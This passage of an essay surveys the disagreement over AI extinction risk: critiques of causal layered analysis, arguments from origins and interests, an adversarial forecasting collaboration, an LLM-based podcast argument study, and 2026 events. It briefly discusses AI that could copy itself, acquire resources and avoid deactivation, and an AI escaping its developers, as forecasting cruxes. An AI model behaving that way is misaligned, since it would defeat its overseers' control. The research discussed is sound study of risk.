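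Inayatullah answers that the layers overlap, and that debating what belongs where "defeats the purpose of the layers", which is to help people think in new ways. That is reasonable in a workshop, where an unexpected answer can be a success, but it is a poor defense of a table meant to describe what other people believe.

A better test would be to have several analysts fill in the cells separately for the same four texts, then compare the results. They would probably agree most about the upper rows, where a cell can repeat a figure or mechanism stated in the text, and least about myths. Practitioners don't agree on what the fourth layer contains. *Myth in CLA* proposes dividing it into core beliefs and heroic myths for Chinese users, and *Living between myth and metaphor* notes that analysts often use stories both as metaphors and as myths. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not report checking whether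 separate readers classified their texts the same way. Bareis and colleagues were more careful in their review of journal articles, where readers worked from a coding sheet.

Comparing AI to electricity can support very different views. Dufva and Slotte Dufva find technological determinism in Ng's slogan that AI is "the new electricity", because it presents AI as a force that moves forward naturally and makes everyone richer. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same comparison to argue that change will be slow and that people will stay in control. Ng was thinking of how many industries electricity transformed, while Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of how long the transformation took. An analyst who wrote only "electricity" in a cell would miss this disagreement.

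Riedy (2008), in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, objects to the layers themselves. He argues that the litany and the system layer cover much the same subjects and differ mainly in the quality of the analysis. The worldview and myth layers, he argues, cover a different subject, which is culture. By calling culture deeper, the method favors cultural explanations over others. Inayatullah denied in 1998 that the method privileges any layer, but Riedy quotes a later text in which Inayatullah says the method puts a "higher" value on depth.

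Riedy's objection matters for AI because the upper layers, which cover numbers and mechanisms, include economists' estimates of whether automated research will speed up or fade. These estimates are more useful for forecasting than anything in the bottom row of the table. An analyst who rushes past them to the myths will learn more about the people making forecasts than about what they are trying to predict.

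He also complains that the method provides no way to judge which worldview is better. He would rank worldviews by how developed they are and how many people and other beings they take into account. That might help someone choose between moral outlooks, though many people will dislike his assumption that some participants have not reached the level of consciousness the method requires. It would not help anyone decide whether superintelligence is dangerous, since a person can care about every living thing and still be wrong about AI.

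### Whether a myth causes a belief

Finding a myth in a text doesn't show that the myth produced the argument. The writer may have become convinced for other reasons and then looked for a vivid image. The Turku post raises a similar problem about the layers above, which is whether explanations at the system layer are evidence for a worldview or whether people need the worldview before they can explain anything.

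One way to tell whether experience shapes a person's story about AI, or the reverse, is to see which changes first. Milojević writes that she distrusted technology for most of her life. She then tried ChatGPT, which did in minutes some work that had taken her days and corrected her English without the cost of a copy editor. She began to describe herself as partly in love with it only after that, so her experience seems to have changed her story. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that influence can also run upward through the layers.

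A myth that everybody has known for decades also cannot explain why someone changes their mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had presumably heard of Frankenstein and the Terminator long before he began warning the public about AI in 2023. He said the abilities of new models had changed his view. The old stories may instead have made his warning easier for other people to believe.

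The evidence from governments is also mixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that official strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. But the strategies differed in their politics and economics and led to different paths of development, so the shared story about AI cannot fully explain the countries' policies.

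Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic thinking in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for regulating a model. They argue that this equates scale with danger, but officials may have chosen the threshold because computing power is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews to find out. It would also help to randomly assign people to read the same facts with the stream, the frog or electricity as the guiding image, and then ask them for a forecast.

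### The argument from origins

Some critics use the layers, or something like them, as a reason to reject the doom view. In a 2025 Vox article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the journalist Sigal Samuel called the claim that AI will kill everyone a worldview rather than an argument. She contends that Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to adopt a whole way of seeing the world, in which the conclusion already follows.

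The doom view does depend on background assumptions, and authors do sell books. But Narayanan and Kapoor also call their own position a worldview, and they have sold a skeptical book, *AI Snake Oil*. A position can be part of a worldview and still contain an argument with premises, as the doom view does. The charge is stronger if it means that no possible event would change the believer's mind. Someone who treats well-behaved models as deceptive and badly behaved models as proof of doom has made that belief impossible to test. That is a fault in how a person handles evidence, and people in any camp can have it.

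Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more historical argument in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which Bareis and colleagues list as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve humans through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the pursuit of AGI and much of the fear of it. They also argue that the movements inherited ideas from the eugenics movement of the early 20th century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

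Much of the overlap is real. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that became MIRI, hoping to bring about superintelligence, and only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone. Bostrom helped found an international association of transhumanists. This history explains why a small group was discussing superintelligence long before most computer scientists took it seriously.

The bundle explains less about who is right. It includes people who want to halt AI and people who want to speed it up, so membership cannot explain why either group reached its conclusion. It also leads critics to blur real differences. Bareis and colleagues name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Altman together with Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, and write that they stem from the longtermist movement, although Andreessen treats "existential risk" as an enemy slogan in his manifesto. Some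 of the best-known people who warn of extinction, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to the subject from mainstream machine learning research.

Even a complete history of the belief would not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him as he dozed and saw a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, and the dream is no evidence either way. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to show that AI systems are biased. If an idea's bad origins were enough to refute it, they would also discredit many of the studies that DAIR relies on.

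### When origins and interests matter

Origins do matter when people have to rely on someone's word instead of checking the argument. The value of a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real. In terms of probability,

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a listener puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would warn in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. Her warning multiplies the listener's odds by 4 and raises the probability to about 31 percent. A company executive who gains attention from warnings would give one in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and 75 percent where it isn't. His warning multiplies the odds by only 1.2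 and raises the probability to about 12 percent.

The executive's interest makes his warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning isn't evidence against the danger either. Critics go too far when they conclude that his claim is false because he profits from making it. The same formula gives extra weight to people who speak against their interests, such as an employee who gives up valuable shares to criticize a company.

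If 500 people fear superintelligence because they read the same few blogs, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 500 people who reached the same view independently. Funding can have a similar effect, even when everyone is honest. A foundation that pays for research into extinction will tend to get more arguments about extinction. Some of them may be good, but nobody has looked equally hard for arguments on the other side.

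Inayatullah gives an example of how interests limit what people can consider. He ran a workshop for the senior managers of an Australian university about a cut in government funding, and found it the least satisfying of all his analyses. This was because everyone's job depended on the usual way of thinking about money, and they could hardly step outside it. Staff at AI companies are in much the same position when they discuss whether their industry should exist.

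Many of the critics also have a stake in their own views. DAIR's work attracts support because people believe that present harms deserve more attention than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a large readership as skeptics and would find it embarrassing to be wrong. Academics who study the hidden assumptions of technologists would lose their subject if there were none. Inayatullah admits that causal layered analysis is itself part of a worldview, and he has spent much of his career teaching it.

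Schmer-Galunder applies this kind of scrutiny to her own field. She writes that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial governments, which wanted to classify the people they ruled. She still uses those concepts to criticize AI developers, because anthropologists have spent most of a century examining and correcting their mistakes. That is a good reason to keep using them, and it would be an equally good reason to keep an idea that began among transhumanists.

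A critic's interests matter less when others can easily check the claim. When researchers report that a hiring program marks down women's résumés, anyone with access to the program can test it with matched applications, and it makes little difference who paid for the study. A claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, or that it never will, is much harder to check in advance, so readers have to rely more on the judgment of the person making it.

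## What studies of the disagreement found

Searching texts for hidden myths leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. Two research groups have studied the disagreement over AI risk more systematically. One asked opponents to argue with each other for eight weeks, and the other split hundreds of recorded arguments into premises to see where they conflict.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. Some participants were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI risk before and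 couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025.

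The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Each also had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

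The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed billions would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The debate changed the forecasts very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even that small convergence was partly due to events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

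Final forecasts also varied widely within the concerned group, from 2.4 to 55 percent, so some of its members were further apart than the two groups' medians. The group's lowest forecast was very close to the sceptics' highest, which was 2 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides had misunderstood each other. Differences in expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap, while differences over the longer term explained more. The researchers also saw signs of a disagreement, much broader than AI, about how to reason about the future, but they did not study it in detail.

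The evidence about misunderstanding comes mainly from a final survey in which participants listed the best arguments on each side. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real cases behind them. The sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies careless. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The researchers never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained that it had not. So "moderate" seems about right.

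### Which events would change their minds

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

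Each question received two scores. The first, the value of information, is how much someone can expect the answer to change their own forecast. It is high if the event would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. The second, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. It is negative if the answer would probably widen the gap.

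In a hypothetical example, a concerned person thinks AI is 80 percent likely to show certain dangerous capabilities by 2030, and a sceptic thinks it is 10 percent likely.

| | Concerned person's forecast of catastrophe | Sceptic's forecast of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| If the capabilities appear | 24% | 0.75% | about 23 |
| If they do not appear | 4% | 0.05% | about 4 |

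Both people's forecasts are consistent. For the concerned person, 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 20, and for the sceptic, 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.12. The concerned person's forecast will move by 6.4 points on average, and the sceptic's by about 0.13. But the sceptic's forecast will move more in relative terms, because 0.13 is larger than their starting forecast of 0.12.

For this reason the researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can matter more than one from 15 to 18. If p is a person's forecast now and q is their forecast after an answer, the change counts as

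q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The researchers then compared it with the value of consulting an oracle that knows whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the question has about 5 percent of the oracle's value for the concerned person and 11 percent for the sceptic. Real participants' own best questions had similar values, with medians of 5.3 percent for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the sceptics.

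Calculating the value of discrimination requires a single probability for the event, but the two people disagree about it, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, and the square root of 4 × 1/9 is 2/3, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. The expected gap is then 0.4 × 23.25 + 0.6 × 3.95, or about 11.7 points, so learning the answer to the question would close roughly two-fifths of the disagreement, measured in points.

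The pair would not see it that way, because each expects the other's forecast to be the one that changes. The sceptic thinks the capabilities probably won't appear, and so expects the concerned person to end up at about 6 percent on average. The concerned person expects the sceptic to reach about 0.6 percent, which leaves a gap of more than 19 points. If the capabilities appear, the gap widens in percentage points but narrows as a ratio, with the concerned person's forecast going from 167 times the sceptic's to 32 times.

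None of the real questions came close to closing two-fifths of the gap. The best of them was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap for the median pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates of the risk if the evaluators didn't find these abilities. Even then, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall only from 25 to 22.8 percent. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, if the evaluators did find these abilities, but gave that only a 1 percent chance.

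Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that 2030 is too early to settle a question about 2100. Arithmetic also limits how much sceptics can expect to raise their estimates, so small expected changes are not a sign of stubbornness. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because one-tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

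Learning the answers to several popular questions would not have changed the risk estimate of the median person on either side. These included whether US economic growth would average 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI, and whether AI would divide the political parties. Whether worldwide growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070 mattered a lot to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI that productive must be dangerous, and others that people could get that much growth from AI only if they had it under control.

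Each group would learn most by 2030 from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For the sceptics, this meant the median superforecaster putting extinction at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it meant at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates of the danger. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers, so the question about the researchers would probably widen the gap, by about 10 percent for the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers, and think they would more likely take the change as a sign that good new evidence had turned up. That is reasonable, but it means the two sides will often learn what counts as good evidence from different people.

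All of these figures are unstable. The concerned group estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the later one worse. Its median forecast was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent on a similar question with about an hour to think, so the incidents raised the group's forecast the first time and slightly lowered it the second. Most concerned participants also said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet some cited attention from policymakers when they lowered their forecasts a few weeks later.

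### The next thousand years

The two groups had similar expectations of AI's abilities. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group's was 88 percent. They disagreed much more about what happens afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450 and three sceptics said it would never happen.

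Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed some of the sceptics about those extra centuries. Some expected a long tail of tasks that AI still could not do, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought societies might build powerful AI but not use it widely, either because of the cost or by choice. The median sceptic gave this limited use a 20 percent chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4 percent. The sceptics' reasons are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow change, though few economists would expect diffusion to take 400 years.

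The groups also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Sceptics thought that goals requiring human extinction were a small fraction of all possible goals. One of them, whom the researchers call Blake, asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI could drive people extinct without hating them if it wanted the land and energy they use. Blake's comparison is a fair answer to stories of deliberate extermination, but it doesn't address the concern about resources well, because people have wiped out many species without trying to.

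Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agreed. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group put 35 percent on the years before 2100 and very little on the rest. The sceptics put 7.6 percent on the years before 2100, 12 percent on the following century and 20 percent on the years from then until 3023. (Each figure is a separate median, so they do not add up exactly.)

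This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the totals cover different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02 percent. On a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the sceptics were slightly more pessimistic, at 4 percent against the concerned group's 2. People can recover from such a fall, but not from extinction. Many participants also pointed out that there is no evidence anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

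Still, the result rules out a simple split over whether AI is dangerous. The groups also disagree about the chance of mass death, not only about whether a few people would survive. Their median estimates of the probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32 percent and 1 percent.

### Two standards of proof

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, might end within a lifetime. The concerned group thought it stranger to expect people to remain safe alongside something much smarter than they are.

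The sceptics relied on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Societies have usually changed slowly, and the computer disaster predicted for the year 2000 mostly did not happen. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group thought the past was a poor guide to something without precedent, so they were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the one behind the doom view.

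A concerned participant called Teshi pointed out that the two sides also multiply probabilities for opposite outcomes. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five conditions, each with a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones hold. The chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The chance of extinction is then about 8 percent if those are the conditions for extinction, and about 92 percent if they are the conditions for survival.

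Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain proves very little until someone has shown that the list is complete. Catastrophe is more likely than any one chain suggests if it can happen by several routes, and the same is true of survival. It is more useful to ask whether a failure at one step would stop the process or only delay it.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the dispute reflects a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves rather than the people who hold them, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record.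 This probably explains part of the difference, but nobody has tested it. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues would have to run the same exercise on another topic, preferably one where the people worried about AI are defending the historical record.

A commenter who accepted this explanation replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them, and that failing to persuade a group of smart people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against such an argument. This point has some force, but those records are mostly on political questions that resolve within two years. On AI, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected a system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, about ten years later than one did. Their doubts are a much better reason to check the argument carefully than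 to reject it.

The sceptics said that a real demonstration of dangerous behavior would impress them. This demand makes sense if small disasters will come before large ones, but not if people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. How much evidence someone should demand therefore depends partly on how they expect AI to develop, so the two sides can't settle the standard of proof without debating that too.

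### Splitting arguments into premises

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, revised in September), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to map the same dispute without the participants' help. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives.

Two language models read what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and picked out the conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their answers and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For example, "AI systems train on computers connected to the internet" is a fact, and "superintelligence will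 arrive gradually" is a forecast. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed to make sense.

The researchers paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions in 82 percent of these pairs. For each such pair, they looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root disagreement if settling another clash would not resolve it.

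One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks that superintelligence will come step by step, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, and that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy compares permanently controlling a machine that rewrites itself to building a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, their seven clashes come from three disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to failures that allow no second chance.

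The table below shows how the roots of disagreement divided across all the pairs on existential risk. The right-hand column gives the baseline, the share we would expect if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
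| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only about two-fifths of the premises. Facts are the most common type of premise but cause about half as many disagreements as expected. They still cause more than values do. All the root disagreements come from the same 193 conclusions, so the effective sample is much smaller than the thousands of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and the differences from the baseline held up for every type except definitions.

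Optimists and pessimists talking about the same topic used roughly the same mix of premises, which is evidence against the idea that one side argues from values and the other from facts. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. This is consistent with worried people relying on longer arguments, but the difference is very small.

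### Design or emergence

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side and summed up the debate over existential risk as a choice between design and emergence. In the design view, AI is a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate and control, while in the emergence view it results from a process and can have abilities and failures that no one foresaw.

The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that today's AI is narrow and there is no believable path to superintelligence soon. Another optimistic argument was that evolution gave people their drive to dominate, so a machine designed by engineers would not have it. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was much like MIRI's. They argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people.

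The contrast is helpful because it focuses on how AI gets its behavior, which researchers can study. But calling AI "designed" doesn't fully support the optimists' case, because training produces behavior that nobody wrote down. LeCun himself says that explicit safeguards such as "obey humans" are possible in a different kind of AI built around set objectives, but that language models can't be controlled this way. His optimism is therefore partly about a design that companies would have to adopt.

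The emergence side also has more to prove, because an AI system could regularly surprise its makers without wanting power. The models produced the lists of arguments, but the researchers matched the two sides and chose the labels by hand, so "design or emergence" is partly their interpretation.

### What the podcast study could miss

A podcast host chooses the guests and asks the questions. The study's list of topics seems to reflect those choices, with 209 entries on extinction, 57 on surveillance and privacy, and 50 on bias and discrimination. Critics who put present harms first would probably map the disagreement differently.

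The use of language models adds more uncertainty. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against model-written summaries, so they could not have spotted anything the summaries left out. They also did not check the later step, in which models decided where two people disagree. For existential risk, the first two models found the same clash in about 74 percent of cases, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85 percent of the time.

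Unstated values are a harder problem. Speakers left 42.5 percent of the value premises unstated, and the models filled them in on the assumption that each speaker's argument was coherent. By default, a model will supply the premise that human extinction would be terrible. That is surely right for most guests, but some effective accelerationists would accept machines replacing people, and a guest who held that view without saying so could pass for an ordinary optimist.

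Koçak and colleagues answer that their method finds value disputes where they exist. In one example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that 80 percent of conversations with its companion made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about AI in relationships because he prefers real human contact, a preference that no survey of users' moods would change. Every clash the models found between the two was about values. Across the whole debate over AI companions, values made up about 30 percent of the roots of disagreement, compared with 11 percent for existential risk.

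They also say that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion when opponents had months to bring up their values. This is much less convincing, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked for probabilities, so the participants naturally argued about what would happen. A forecasting exercise can't show that values matter little in the wider dispute.

The five types do not include disagreements about standards of evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that the case for existential risk has no testable hypotheses and amounts to speculation. The models compared this with Yudkowsky's account of an AI escaping from its developers and recorded a disagreement about facts, but the two men mainly disagree about what sort of claim deserves to be taken seriously. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When the models invented labels such as "epistemic" for a few clashes of this kind,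 the researchers classified them as disagreements about values. Some of the shares in the table therefore include an unknown number of disputes over the standard of proof.

### Which kind of worldview divides people

A worldview can be a causal picture, a set of values or a standard of proof. Both studies suggest that causal pictures matter most in the disagreement over whether AI will destroy humanity. The podcast guests disagreed mainly about what would cause what and how quickly, and the forecasters disagreed about timing, goals and how well society would respond. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for this conclusion, but most participants in both were already willing to discuss extinction at length.

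The evidence about standards of proof comes mostly from the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration. They understood each other fairly well but still changed their views very little, which suggests that their standards of proof may differ. But different causal pictures could produce much the same result. Someone who thinks AI will stay under control for centuries could doubt a scenario set in 2045 without having an unusual standard of proof.

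Neither study offers much evidence that the two sides want different futures. But both mainly examined what people think will happen, and values matter more when people are deciding what to do about it. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI will eliminate jobs, but half of their root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that is good on average justifies emergency action for the people it harms.

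People with very different forecasts can also want the same policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high".

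## Predictions compared with events up to December 2026

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day meeting between a few people from opposing camps. They included Kapoor from the normal-technology side and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. The group looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and was surprised to find none.

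The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then drafted a joint essay with both of them, along with Narayanan and *AI 2027*'s Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Asterisk published the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It is a good starting point for checking forecasts because both sides approved the wording in advance.

### What the two sides agreed on

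They agreed that AI is a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any human task as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected people to move to other tasks as AI took over some of theirs. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it would matter at least as much as the internet. But none of them would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

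Both sides also agreed on a list of policies. They thought that since nobody has solved alignment, society needs safeguards that work without it, and that current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models, and they wanted the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They wanted governments to build technical expertise and watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

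Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed with the *AI 2027* team about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so developers would need years of feedback from real use. The *AI 2027* team expects automated AI research to get there much sooner. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan did not name a result that would count against their view.

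The blogger theahura (2026) suggests in *AI is not a normal technology* that companies could get around the need for feedback by paying people to record themselves doing a job, then training the next model on the recordings. Companies can certainly do this, but the recordings show what competent people do, and AI models make new kinds of mistakes, so some of the learning would probably still have to happen on the job.

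Some people think AGI has already arrived. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, but his definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Strong AGI would have to handle nearly all of that, so the dispute about the laboratory remains open.

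The benchmark forecast is coming true early. The joint essay named ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, as one AI might master by 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already reports a score of 99.9 percent for the model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent, at about 40 minutes per task. A model that fails more than a quarter of the time is too unreliable for work such as booking travel, so the forecast about errands still looks reasonable. Neither result shows which side is right, because both thought AI might master benchmarks quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor said beforehand that high scores would not mean AI could do the job.

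### Mathematics and the rest of science

The forecast about discovery has been the least accurate. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

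An OpenAI model also solved the famous Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in 88 hours (Mukunda, 2026, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*). In November, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of work. Later that month, in the week of the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory (Bauschard, 2026, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*).

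In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during the wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a whole year, so the annual rate was 16 times the old record.

Whether the shared forecast has failed depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. People chose the problems, but a doctoral student still gets credit for answering a question an adviser supplied. If mathematics counts as a science, both sides were wrong by more than two years. The forecast may still hold if a discovery has to start with a question the AI chose or end with a test in the physical world.

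Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a computer can check a formal proof, and nobody has to grow cells or wait for patients to recover. The same is partly true of theoretical physics, where Anthropic's model solved two open problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Biology is less favorable. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins shaped by GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in laboratory tests. That success rate of about 11 percent may be very useful, but finding the 35 still required making and testing all 322.

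Skill in mathematics also carries over imperfectly to other computer work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics. It scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

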